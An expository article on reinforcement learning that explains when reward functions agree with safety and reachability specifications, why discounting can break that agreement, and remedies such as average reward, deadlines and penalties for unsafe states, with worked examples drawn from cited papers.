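# Making a reward function agree with safety and reachability specifications, and shaping it to guide a learning agent

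## Rewards, specifications and what it means for them to agree

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward in the long run. People choose how the reward is calculated. Game-playing programs, robot controllers and large language models have all been trained partly in this way.

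Designers often start with a requirement in words, such as that a warehouse robot should deliver its box and never hit anything. A specification is such a requirement written in formal notation, which each run of the system either satisfies or violates. Turning the requirement into a reward takes further decisions. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) lists some of them for such a robot: when to give the reward, how heavily to weigh a collision against a successful move, and how finely to divide the feedback along the way. The requirement settles none of these, so the behaviour that earns the most reward may not be the behaviour that best satisfies the specification. Designers also add amounts to the reward, called shaping terms, to guide the agent while it learns. These can restore or destroy the agreement between reward and specification.

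### The decision process

The usual model of the environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, an initial state s₀, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action. The sets of states and actions are finite in what follows.

A run is an infinite sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … of states and actions. An episode that ends is treated as a run that stays in its last state forever and earns no further reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it takes the whole history so far and returns a probability for each action. A stationary deterministic policy looks only at the current state and always picks the same action there. The policy and the process together determine the probability of any event, such as "the run enters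 state 5".

The learner does not know the transition probabilities. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) describe it as interacting with a simulator, which may be the real robot, through two operations. One resets the system to s₀, and the other takes an action and produces a next state.

A reward function attaches a number r to each step. The discounted return of a run is

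r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies strictly between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite, and it makes a reward count for less the later it comes. The value of a policy is its expected return from s₀, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. In a finite process one never has to look far for an optimal policy: Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, restate the classical result that some stationary deterministic policy attains the maximum, and does so from every initial state at once.

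### Specifications as sets of runs

A specification contains no numbers. It is simply the set of runs that count as good.

A safety specification, written □S and read "always S", requires every state of the run to lie in a given safe set S. A reachability specification, written ◇T and read "eventually T", requires some state of the run to lie in a given target set T. (Some authors write G and F instead of □ and ◇.) One state outside S proves that a run has violated the safety specification, but no finite sequence of safe states proves that it never will. For reachability, one state in T proves success, and a finite sequence of states outside T does not by itself rule out reaching T later.

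Most practical tasks require both safety and reachability. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) presents the safety specification alongside the reach-avoid specification, in which the system must reach the target while remaining in the safe set. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reach-avoid using the hitting time, the first step at which the run is in the target. A run succeeds if its hitting time is finite and it has entered no unsafe state before then. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter specification for a small Pac-Man game, "always no ghost, and eventually food". If a ghost catches the player after the food is eaten, the run fails under this formula but succeeds under the reach-avoid definition. The difference disappears when the episode ends at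 the target.

Because the environment is random, each policy has a satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a run under that policy belongs to the good set. One can look for a policy that maximises this probability, or only for one that clears some threshold p. Zeitler and colleagues note that for safety and for reachability, some stationary deterministic policy maximises the satisfaction probability. The same holds for reach-avoid, since one can turn every unsafe state into a dead end and treat the result as a reachability problem.

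There are finitely many stationary deterministic policies, so we can compare the reward and the specification in a table with one row per policy, one column for the policy's value and another for its satisfaction probability. Each column has a maximum, and the reward and specification disagree when the two maxima are in different rows.

Some tasks need memory. Jothimurugan and colleagues give the example of travelling from s to t and then back to s. A state halfway along the path ought to earn one reward on the way out and another on the way back, but a reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot distinguish the two. The standard solution is to run a small automaton alongside the process, whose state ("heading out", "heading back" or "done") is updated each time the system moves. The learner then works in an enlarged process whose states are pairs (s, u), where s is the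 state of the environment and u is the state of the automaton, and the reward may depend on both. Alur and colleagues show that, for a reward produced by such an automaton, each policy in the enlarged process has exactly the same value as the corresponding history-dependent policy in the original. Enlarging the process also allows many complex tasks to be expressed as safety, reachability or reach-avoid problems. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* that goals over finite runs become reachability goals. For the much wider class of ω-regular specifications, which includes every formula of the usual temporal logic, one first finds the states from which success is certain and then maximises the probability of reaching them.

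### Why agreement matters

A standard learning algorithm receives states and rewards, but not the specification. Even a correct formula therefore has no effect on training until someone turns it into a reward. The formula can also be used to check the finished policy, as Alur and colleagues stress, but that check happens after training.

Better learning does not help when the reward function and the specification disagree. A strong learner will reliably find the policy with the highest value, even if that policy violates the specification in one run out of ten, whereas a weak learner may happen to find a policy that satisfies the specification and keep it because it finds nothing with a higher value.

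In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) usefully separate the question of what the task is from the question of which signal conveys it to the learner. They treat reward as an answer only to the second question. Here, the specification defines the task and the reward is a translation of it, so we can ask how faithful that translation is.

### Four senses of agreement

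Authors mean at least four different things when they say that a reward agrees with a specification.

What they usually mean is that every policy that is optimal for the reward also maximises the satisfaction probability. A reward with this property is a *consistent* reward. In symbols, with Opt for the set of optimal policies, R for the reward and φ for the specification,

Opt(R) ⊆ Opt(φ).

Consistency requires every reward-optimal policy to be specification-optimal. The reverse requirement would be too weak, because a reward of zero everywhere makes all policies optimal and so would satisfy it, yet the agent would learn nothing from that reward. The two sets of optimal policies need not be equal. For example, if five policies reach the target with certainty and only the fastest is reward-optimal, the reward is still consistent.

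Consistency is easy to achieve for a single, fully known process. The designer can compute a specification-optimal policy by other means and give the agent a reward of 1 each time it does what that policy would do. But learning is then unnecessary, because the policy is already known. Alur and colleagues therefore require the inclusion to hold for any transition probabilities, since the designer doesn't know them in practice. Their translation from specification to reward may use the states, the actions and the labels that mark which states are targets or unsafe, but not the transition probabilities. They prove that no such translation exists for discounted rewards and reachability.

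Consistency constrains only exactly optimal policies, which training seldom produces. A stronger condition, which Alur and colleagues call *robustness*, requires that for every tolerance ε > 0 there is some ε′ > 0 such that any policy within ε′ of the best value is within ε of the best satisfaction probability. Every robust translation is consistent, but the converse fails. Suppose an agent on a ledge can stay, which gives a reward of 0, or step off, which gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. The optimal value is 0, and only a policy that never steps off attains it, so the reward is consistent with "always on the ledge". With γ at 0.9, a policy that steps off with probability 0.001 at each step has value −0.001 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.999), or about −0.01. Yet over an unending run this agent leaves the ledge with probability 1, so its satisfaction probability is 0. Making the probability of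 stepping off smaller brings the value as close to 0 as one likes, but the satisfaction probability stays at 0 unless the agent never steps off. Such policies are realistic, because many learning methods leave some randomness in the policy so that the agent keeps exploring.

In the next sense of agreement, a reward is *certifying* if its optimal value shows whether any policy can meet the specification. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) construct such a reward in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*. They design a switch that decides, moment by moment, whether an untrusted controller or a safe backup flies an aircraft. The goal is to use the untrusted controller as much as possible without the aircraft ever entering an unsafe state. They alter the reward so that if an optimal policy for the altered reward has a non-negative value, that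 policy is safe and is also the best of the safe policies under the original reward. Consistency alone does not provide this information. If no policy can satisfy a specification with probability above 0.3, a consistent reward still has an optimal policy, but that policy's value need not show that it fails with probability at least 0.7.

Finally, we may want the reward to rank all policies, including the bad ones, in the same order as the specification does. We call such a reward *order-matching*. Abel and colleagues study this problem for orderings of deterministic policies in general. In their definition, a reward realises an ordering when the policies' values from the start state fall in that order. They prove that no reward realises some orderings, and they give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists.

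One of their examples has only two states with two actions in each, so there are four policies. All are acceptable except the one that takes the second action in both states. No reward function can make exactly the three acceptable policies optimal, because the second action would have to be as good as the first in each state, and taking it in both would then be optimal too. If the acceptable policies may differ in value, a reward function can make each of them better than the unacceptable one by giving the second action a lower reward in both states.

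A specification orders policies by their probability of satisfying it, and this ordering tends to have many ties. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that when both the policy and the environment are deterministic, a temporal formula can sort policies into only two classes. An order-matching reward would have to give every policy in the satisfying class the same value. A discounted reward for reaching a target does not, because it gives quicker arrivals a higher value. Few designers would object to that, but they might well object to the ties. In a grid with a goal square and a fire square, an example Abel and colleagues borrow from a textbook, walking straight into the fire and standing still forever both have a reach-avoid probability of 0, yet most people would want the reward to separate them. So although order-matching implies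 consistency, it is often more than anyone needs and sometimes undesirable.

### The two-route example

A process with six states is enough to show that a natural reward can fail the ordinary test of consistency. The states are a start, a target, a pit and three corridor states. The agent's only choice is between two routes at the start. The short route takes one step and enters the target with probability 0.9 and the pit with probability 0.1. The long route goes through the corridor and always reaches the target in four steps. The reward is 1 for entering the target and 0 otherwise, the discount factor is 0.9, and the episode ends at the target or the pit. The specification is to reach the target without falling into the pit.

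The short route succeeds with probability 0.9. Any reward comes on the first step (t = 0) and is not discounted, so the route's value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The long route always succeeds, but its reward comes on the fourth step (t = 3). With a discount factor of 0.9, its value is 0.9³ = 0.729.

| Route | Steps to target | Value | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Long | 4 | 0.729 | 1 |

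An agent that learns perfectly will take the short route, because it is optimal for the reward, and will fall into the pit on about one run in ten. The long route, which is optimal for the specification, avoids the pit altogether.

This reward seems carefully designed, since the agent receives it only for doing exactly what the designer asked. Palasamudram and colleagues attribute the problem to how time is scored. A reachability specification in effect gives a run 1 if it ever visits the target, while a discounted reward gives it γᵏ if the first visit is at position k. (They count from the state rather than from the step that enters it, so their exponent is larger by one. This multiplies every score by the same factor and changes no comparison.) Without the discount, the two routes would be worth 0.9 and 1, and every policy's value would equal its probability of satisfying the specification,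 so the reward and the specification would agree completely.

If the agent follows a mixed policy that takes the long route with probability q, its value is 0.9 − 0.171q and its satisfaction probability is 0.9 + 0.1q. A learner that increases its value in small steps therefore becomes less likely to satisfy the specification with each step.

The optimal value cannot serve as a certificate either. It is 0.9, which the agent would also earn from a perfectly safe route of two steps. The value alone therefore does not distinguish a task the agent can complete with certainty from one it can complete with probability at most 0.9.

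### Two kinds of shaping term

Abel and colleagues, following earlier work, distinguish two roles of reward, which are to define the task and to provide "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it in reasonable time. Jothimurugan and colleagues criticize ordinary reward design for mixing the two. The same distinction applies to the shaping terms a designer adds to the reward. Some leave the optimal policy unchanged and only guide learning, while others can change the optimal policy and therefore the task.

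Some added reward terms provably leave the optimal policy unchanged. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) adds a term that scores how close the current state is to meeting the requirements on reaching the target and on comfort, so the agent gets feedback throughout the task. The term is derived from a potential, a function of the state alone, so an optimal policy under the new reward is still optimal under the old one. The paper treats the safety requirements as separate constraints and keeps them out of the reward. Other terms are intended to change which policy is optimal. For example, the altered reward of Miller and colleagues is meant to favour a different policy where the original reward would favour an unsafe one.

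In the two-route example, a term that preserves the optimal policy would help the agent learn in fewer episodes that the short route has the higher return, and so bring it to the edge of the pit sooner. To get the agent into the corridor, the designer needs a term that changes the optimal policy, such as a sufficiently large penalty for entering the pit. But a term that changes the optimal policy can also make it less safe. Suppose the designer also subtracts a small amount c from the reward at every step to discourage delay. The short route takes one step and loses c, while the long route takes four and loses about 3.4c after discounting. If c is large enough, it will cancel the effect of the penalty and send the agent back to the short route.

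## Why discounting can break the agreement

In the two-route example, the reward and the specification disagree because the discount factor is too low. The short route is worth 0.9 whatever γ is, since its only reward comes on the first step. The long route is worth γ³, which exceeds 0.9 once γ is above about 0.9655. At γ = 0.97, the long route is worth 0.913, so the reward is consistent with the specification.

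This repair works because the long route takes exactly four steps. Suppose a loop replaces the corridor. Each time the agent goes round, it enters the target with probability q and otherwise returns to the start, where it may choose again. An agent that keeps going round reaches the target with probability 1, however small q is. Each round either pays 1 at once or puts the agent back where it was one step later, so the value V of going round satisfies V = q + (1 − q)γV, which gives

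V = q / (1 − γ(1 − q)).

| γ | Value of the loop, q = 0.01 | Value of the loop, q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The short route is still worth 0.9. With q at 0.01, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 is just enough to make the loop the better choice. If q is 0.001 instead, the loop's value at γ = 0.999 is back at 0.50. The loop is better only when 1 − γ is smaller than about a ninth of q. The designer doesn't know q, and for any γ they pick, a small enough q makes the agent take the short route.

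### The impossibility theorem

Rewarding the agent for going round the loop would work for every positive q, but not if q is zero, because the loop then never reaches the target and the short route is the right choice. A designer who knows nothing about the transition probabilities cannot rule out that q is zero.

Alur and colleagues construct a four-state process and prove that, for every reward function and every discount factor γ below 1, some choice of transition probabilities makes the reward inconsistent with "eventually reach the target". The states are a start, a target, a waiting state and a dead state. At the start, the agent chooses between two actions. The direct action leads to the target with probability p and otherwise to the dead state. The indirect action leads to the waiting state, where the agent stays with probability w at each step and otherwise moves to the target. The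 designer knows this layout but not p or w.

Suppose some reward and some γ were consistent for all values of p and w. We can assume every reward lies between 0 and 1, because shifting and rescaling all the rewards does not change which policy is best.

1. Set p and w to 1. The direct action now always reaches the target, and the indirect action leaves the agent waiting forever. A consistent reward must give the direct action a higher return. Call the difference ε.
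2. Choose a number of steps t large enough that γᵗ/(1 − γ) is at most ε/2. All the rewards after step t together cannot add more than this.
3. Lower w to just below 1, so that the agent almost certainly waits for at least t steps. The indirect action now reaches the target with probability 1. Compared with waiting forever, its expected return has risen by at most ε/2 from late rewards, plus a contribution from the rare runs that leave early. By taking w close enough to 1, we can keep that contribution below ε/8.
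4. Lower p to just below 1, so that the expected return of the direct action falls by at most ε/4. The direct action still earns at least ε/8 more than the indirect one, yet it reaches the target with probability p, which is less than 1.

So the policy with the higher value has the lower satisfaction probability, which contradicts the assumption. The proof depends on our choosing p and w after the designer has fixed the reward and γ. It allows the reward for a step to depend on earlier steps in any way, so giving the reward a memory does not help. Adding a penalty for the dead state does not help either, because the theorem already covers every reward that contains one.

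Alur and colleagues note that the proof adapts to safety. One way to adapt it is to suppose that one action leads to permanent safety or immediate failure, each with probability one half, and the other leads to a room where the agent stays safe forever. A consistent reward must give the room a higher value by some margin. Now suppose that at each step in the room, the agent has a tiny probability δ of entering an unsafe state. If δ is small enough, the discounted value barely changes and the room still has the higher value. But over an infinite run the agent is certain to enter an unsafe state, so the room's probability of satisfying the specification drops from 1 to 0, while the other action's remains one half.

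### Why small changes matter so much

Discounting can break the agreement because a small change in the transition probabilities changes a discounted value only slightly but can make a satisfaction probability jump, as in the leaking room.

Alur and colleagues apply the word *robust* to specifications as well as translations. A specification is robust if a policy that is optimal in a slightly inaccurate copy of the process is nearly optimal in the process itself. Discounted rewards have this property, but safety specifications don't. For example, suppose an agent in a safe state has one action that keeps it there and another that drops it into an unsafe state. The best policy is to stay. If the probabilities change by δ, so that staying fails with probability δ at each step and the other action leads to a permanently safe state with probability δ, then staying is certain to fail eventually.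 The best policy is now to take the other action at once, which succeeds with probability δ. In the original process, that policy always fails.

From this they also prove that no robust translation turns safety into a discounted reward, even if the designer may alter the process, for instance by adding states or random exits, provided each step of the altered process uses at most one step of the original. The translation cannot depend on the transition probabilities, so it produces the same discounted task for the original process and for the copy that differs by δ. A policy optimal for that task in the copy is nearly optimal for it in the original. But the safest policy in the copy is the least safe in the original, so near-optimal reward cannot guarantee near-optimal safety.

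### What no learning algorithm can guarantee

These jumps also limit what can be guaranteed about an algorithm after a given amount of training. The standard guarantee is that the result will be "probably approximately correct", or PAC. In the version that Alur and colleagues use, the algorithm outputs a policy after every step, and with a chosen level of confidence, at most N of these policies are more than a tolerance ε below the best. N must be computable in advance from the numbers of states and actions, the size of the specification, ε and the permitted probability of error, and may not depend on the transition probabilities. Such algorithms exist for discounted rewards. Alur and colleagues prove that none exists for safety, and say that the proof can be modified for reachability.

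The argument compares two processes that a learner cannot tell apart in time. The agent starts in a safe state, called home, and may move permanently to another safe state, the refuge. In one process the refuge leaks into an unsafe state with probability δ per step, and in the other home does. For a tolerance below one half, no policy is good enough in both. Suppose an algorithm is guaranteed, with 90% confidence, to output at most 1,000 bad policies. Let δ be 1 in 20,000 and run the algorithm for 2,001 steps. In either process, the chance of no leak is above 90%. Without a leak, the data look the same in both processes, so the algorithm would have to output at most 1,000 policies that are bad for one process and at most 1,000 that are bad for the other. This is impossible because each of the 2,001 policies is bad for at least one of them.

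*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) shows that a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) allows a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee if and only if there is a fixed number H such that the first H steps of a run always decide whether the run satisfies it. "The light is on now and at the next step" meets this condition, but "always safe" and "eventually at the target" do not. In the paper's example, one action can lead to the goal and another to a trap, each with probability p per attempt, and the learner does not know which is which. Until it sees one of these transitions, it can only guess. After N attempts, the probability that it has seen one is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, that is about 1% after 10,000 attempts. The result holds even for a learner that can sample any state and action.

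Unlike the theorem about discounted rewards, these limits apply to every learning method, including those that use no reward. A different reward may restore consistency, but it cannot guarantee how many samples a method will need.

### Average reward

The simplest way to restore consistency is to use average reward instead of discounted reward. For reachability, Alur and colleagues run a two-state automaton alongside the process that gives a reward of 0 per step until the agent reaches the target, and 1 per step forever after. The average reward is 1 for a run that reaches the target, because the initial zeros become a vanishing fraction of the steps, and 0 for a run that never does. A policy's expected average reward therefore equals its probability of reaching the target. For safety, the automaton instead gives 1 per step until the first unsafe state, and 0 forever after.

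This reward is consistent, robust as a translation, and order-matching, and defining it doesn't require knowing the transition probabilities. In the loop example, going round has value 1 for every positive q, so it always has a higher value than the short route.

Without discounting, however, delay no longer lowers the value. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1, in which the agent picks the next state freely and must eventually reach state 1. In state 0, staying has the same value as moving, because the agent can always move later. A policy that picks a highest-valued action in each state may therefore stay in state 0 forever. With discounted rewards, picking a highest-valued action in each state is always optimal.

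Average reward needs more elaborate bookkeeping for more complicated specifications, such as "visit b infinitely often", which a patrol might require. Alur and colleagues prove that no single reward automaton that reads only state labels can handle this specification in every process. An agent that returns to b only at long, regular intervals always satisfies the specification, but it may earn a lower average than one that visits b constantly but risks failing at the start. Alur and colleagues leave open whether an automaton built for a process's particular states and actions could do better.

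Le and colleagues (2024) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that an average reward can agree with any ω-regular specification. They first show that the reward needs memory. Suppose a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that visits once and a car that never visits both end up driving the same stretch of road forever, so a reward without memory gives them the same average, even when the designer knows the process completely.

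The automaton of Le and colleagues records the run's progress through the specification and the transitions it has taken. This record determines which groups of states the agent could apparently stay in forever while satisfying the specification. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step while it stays in such a group and keeps to a prescribed set of actions. If it departs from either, it receives no reward until it takes a new transition. The record may be incomplete at first, so the agent may be rewarded for staying in a group that its actions can take it out of. But if it stays there long enough, it will, with probability 1, take every transition that its actions can cause, so eventually only runs that satisfy the specification are rewarded. Le and colleagues prove that no policy's average reward exceeds its satisfaction probability, and that the two have the same maximum. The translation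 is therefore robust as well as consistent. Because the automaton must store a set of transitions, its size grows exponentially with the number of transitions. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing their probabilities, an automaton of the same size as the one for the specification is enough.

Many algorithms for learning from average reward assume that the agent can get from any part of the process to any other, which fails here because reaching the target is irreversible. Le and colleagues instead solve a sequence of discounted problems. In round k the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the tolerance is 1/k and the permitted probability of error is 1/k². The error probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. Once γ is close enough to 1 for the given process, every round that succeeds gives a policy that is optimal for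 average reward. An algorithm can therefore learn optimal policies for all these specifications in the limit, which answers another question that Alur and colleagues had left open. This doesn't contradict their theorem, because the theorem concerns a γ fixed in advance, while here γ keeps rising as the process stays the same.

Palasamudram and colleagues object that the discount factors in this method are unrelated to the structure of the process, so they don't indicate when the policies become optimal. Their algorithm for reachability uses no rewards. In stage k it assumes that the smallest non-zero transition probability is 1/2ᵏ, and gathers enough samples for a PAC guarantee to hold if that value is low enough. It computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching the target from each state. To deal with endless postponement, it merges into a single state any group of states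 in which the agent could circulate forever. The tolerance halves at each stage. Once it is smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, any policy within the tolerance of optimal must be exactly optimal.

In the loop example with q = 0.001, the guess is low enough from stage 10 onwards, since 1/1,024 is just under 0.001. By then the tolerance is far below the gap of 0.1 between the loop and the short route, so the policy from each stage k ≥ 10 is optimal with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ. But identifying stage 10 as the threshold requires knowing q. The algorithm cannot determine that it has reached this threshold, and the limits on PAC learning imply that no other algorithm could either.

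### Choosing the discount factor for the system

Designers who know something about the process can keep the discount and choose γ accordingly. Alur and colleagues review earlier translations of temporal logic into discounted rewards that are consistent once γ passes a threshold that depends on the transition probabilities.

Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, give a formula for it. Their reward makes a payment of at most U whenever the automaton for the specification enters an accepting state, which it must do infinitely often for the run to succeed. Two things could go wrong. A run might collect several payments and then fail for good, or a successful run might receive its payments so late that they count for little. Let A be the expected number of payments before a run fails for good, B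 the expected number of unpaid steps before success becomes certain, and N the expected number of steps between payments after that. The reward is consistent if

U = 1/A and γ = 1 − 1/(A × N + B).

In one of their grids, A and B are at most about 10 and N is 1, so U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95 are enough.

When A and B are unknown, Shao and Kwiatkowska suggest bounding them by the number of states divided by the smallest non-zero transition probability. As stated, this bound looks too low for some processes. Suppose the agent leaves a rewarding state for good only after three moves in a row succeed, each with probability 0.1, and any failure sends it back. It will return about 1,000 times on average, but the bound for these four states is 40. A cautious designer would need a γ much closer to 1 than this bound implies.

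In their 2023 experiments on that grid, learning failed to find the optimal policy with γ at 0.9 but succeeded at 0.99, and raising γ to 0.995 did no harm. This suggests erring on the high side, but a high γ can leave little difference between the values of a good policy and a bad one. With q = 0.001 and γ = 0.9999, the loop is worth 0.909 and the short route 0.9. The satisfaction probabilities differ by 0.1, but the values differ by only 0.009, so a learner accurate to within 0.01 may still settle on the short route.

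### Deadlines

Another remedy is to change the specification to "reach the target within H steps". Whether a run satisfies the specification then depends only on its first H steps, so PAC guarantees become possible again, and the sum of rewards is finite without discounting.

Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, give an exact reward for reach-avoid with a deadline. The usual formula for the reach-avoid probability involves products and a maximum over time, while standard learning algorithms need a sum of rewards. They make three changes:

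- The state now includes the time remaining.
- An agent that enters the target or an unsafe state stays there.
- The only reward is 1, paid when time runs out if the agent is in the target.

Each run then earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so a policy's value equals its probability of reaching the target in time without first entering an unsafe state. They note that γ can be set to 1. If the specification only requires safety, a run earns 1 if the agent is still safe at the end. They use the reward to train a controller for a drifting car whose state has eight dimensions, including the time remaining.

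The reward agrees exactly with the new specification, but the deadline can change which policy is best. In the two-route example, a deadline of three steps rules out the long route, so the agent should take the short route and risk falling into the pit. With the loop, the best policy is to go round until one step remains and then take the short route, because a 90% chance of reaching the target is better than a chance of q. For q = 0.01 and a deadline of 100 steps, this policy reaches the target with probability 0.963 and falls into the pit in the other 3.7% of runs. Without a deadline, the agent would never need to risk the pit. A longer deadline makes the agent less likely to need the short route, but it also increases the number of combinations of state and remaining time that the agent must learn about.

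One can also put the discount into the specification. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) studies a logic in which "eventually p" has the value λⁿ if p first holds at position n, with λ below 1, and "always p" has the value 1 − λⁿ if p first fails there. PAC learning is possible for this logic, and if every operator uses the same λ, an automaton can supply a discounted reward that matches the formula exactly. But discounting changes the formula's meaning. Under "always p", an agent that stays safe for a long time and then certainly fails scores almost as well as one that never fails. If the task is to reach a target and also to stay safe, the score is the lower of the two values. With λ at 0.99, the best plan is to stay safe for about 69 steps and then head for the target as fast as possible, whether or not that is safe.

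### What a reward can express when the process is known

The impossibility theorem depends on the designer not knowing the transition probabilities. Abel and colleagues study the case in which the designer knows the process, γ is fixed, and the reward may depend only on the current transition. Even then, no such reward can express some tasks. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, which has four acceptable policies, one for each direction. No such reward gives these four policies higher values than all the others, because the policies that mix directions use the same individual moves. Another is a variant of the earlier two-state task that requires the agent to use each action in exactly one state.

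These failures arise because the reward has no memory. If the state also recorded the agent's first direction, a reward could penalize any later change. Memory makes no difference in the impossibility theorem of Alur and colleagues, where the designer lacks information about the process. The lack of memory doesn't matter for a single safety or reachability specification, because some optimal policy for it depends only on the current state.

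When a suitable reward exists, Abel and colleagues find it by linear programming. For each acceptable policy, and for each policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action, they compute how often the agent can expect to visit each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of the unknown rewards weighted by these visit counts, so requiring acceptable policies to have higher values than their neighbours gives a set of linear inequalities. The method can also find a single reward that works in every environment on a finite list, but such a reward may not exist, even when each environment has a suitable reward of its own.

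A 2021 experiment tested the method on the textbook grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways on 35% of its moves. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the agent steers in a safe direction and relies on a slip to carry it forward. With the computed reward, a standard learning algorithm soon found one of these policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour.

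## Penalties for unsafe states and how large they must be

In the two-route example, falling into the pit costs the agent only the reward it would have earned at the target. Suppose the designer also subtracts a penalty P on the step that enters the pit. The short route is then worth 0.9 − 0.1P, while the long route is still worth 0.729. The long route has the higher value when

0.9 − 0.1P < 0.729, which means P > 1.71.

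With a penalty of 2, for example, the short route is worth 0.7, so the agent takes the long one. The reward is now consistent with the specification, although γ is still 0.9.

This calculation uses the probability of falling into the pit and the length of the long route. A designer who knows neither needs a penalty that is sure to be large enough.

### Why looking one step ahead fails

A rule that forbids any action leading directly to an unsafe state can still fail, so it does not make penalties unnecessary. Miller and colleagues show this with a three-state example. Their switch chooses at each step between the untrusted controller and the safe backup. In the first state, the backup keeps the system where it is, and the untrusted controller moves it to a second state. From there, both controllers lead to the third state, which is unsafe. A switch that looks one step ahead allows the untrusted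 controller in the first state, because the second state is not itself unsafe. The system then fails on the next step whichever controller the switch chooses. Looking two steps ahead would prevent this, but any fixed lookahead fails if the passage from the second state to the third is long enough.

The viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. In the three-state example, it contains only the first state. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet unsafe but leads to an unsafe state whatever the agent does. Their example is a car too close to a pedestrian to stop, even if it brakes at once.

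Finding the viability kernel requires a model of the system and can take a lot of computation, so engineers often use a smaller set of states from which the backup controller alone keeps the system safe. Miller and colleagues change one transition in their example to show how much reward this can lose. The untrusted controller now brings the system back from the second state to the first, while the backup still fails from the second. Both states are in the viability kernel, but only the first is in the smaller set. A switch that keeps the system in the smaller set never uses the untrusted controller, so if each use earns a reward of 1, it earns nothing. A switch that always uses the untrusted controller is also safe and earns 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9.

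The designer only has to identify the unsafe states to set a penalty. The agent learns which other states are dangerous because every run that leaves the viability kernel eventually incurs the penalty, which lowers the values of the states along the way.

### A penalty based on the number of states

Let n be the number of states, and let all ordinary rewards lie between 0 and r_max. Miller and colleagues replace the reward for each step taken from an unsafe state with −P, where

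P = r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ)).

The result is the certifying reward described earlier. Its optimal value is at least 0 exactly when a safe policy exists, and in that case any optimal stationary policy is the best safe one. For a deterministic system, the proof has four steps.

1. Some stationary deterministic policy is optimal for the new reward, and it produces a single run.
2. Suppose this run first enters an unsafe state at position k. It cannot have visited any state twice before then, because it would have gone round the same loop forever. So k is at most n − 1.
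3. The ordinary rewards add up to at most r_max/(1 − γ). The penalty at position k subtracts γᵏP, which equals r_max/(1 − γ) divided by γⁿ⁻ᵏ. Since k is less than n, the penalty outweighs all the rewards and the policy's value is negative.
4. A safe policy never incurs the penalty, so it keeps its original value, which is at least 0.

So if a safe policy exists, no unsafe policy can be optimal. The new reward ranks the safe policies as the old one did, so the optimal policy is the best safe policy under the old reward. The ordinary rewards must be nonnegative; otherwise, a safe policy could also have a negative value.

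When transitions are random, an unsafe policy may fail only rarely, and the penalty must make up for this. Miller and colleagues divide by p, the least probability of any path of length n:

P = r_max / (pγⁿ(1 − γ)).

The two-route example has six states, and its least likely path has probability 0.1, so the formula gives a penalty of about 188. The exact threshold is 1.71, or 1.9 if the agent receives the penalty one step after entering the pit, as in this construction. If the designer knows only the smallest transition probability b, Miller and colleagues suggest using bⁿ as a lower bound for p. Here bⁿ is one in a million, and the penalty is about 19 million.

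The formula is loose because it covers every system with n states, including some that need a large penalty. For six states and deterministic transitions, it gives a penalty of 18.8. In one such system, the agent can stay at the start and earn nothing, or pass through three ordinary states and an unsafe one to reach a final state that pays 1 per step forever. If every ordinary step on the way also pays 1, the penalty must exceed 14.2 to keep the agent at the start. A general formula that gives much smaller penalties would therefore have to use more information about the system.

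### When a finite penalty is enough

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that with any penalty above some finite threshold, every optimal controller stays safe when started from any state in the viability kernel. These controllers are also optimal for the constrained task, meaning that no safe controller earns more. Raising the penalty further preserves this result because safe controllers never incur the penalty, so the increase only lowers the value of unsafe ones.

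The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The system is deterministic, and future rewards are discounted.
- Rewards are bounded, and an optimal controller exists for the penalised reward.
- The set of failure states is closed (it contains its own boundary) and absorbing (the system cannot leave it).
- There is a time T within which the system fails from any state outside the viability kernel, whatever the controller does.

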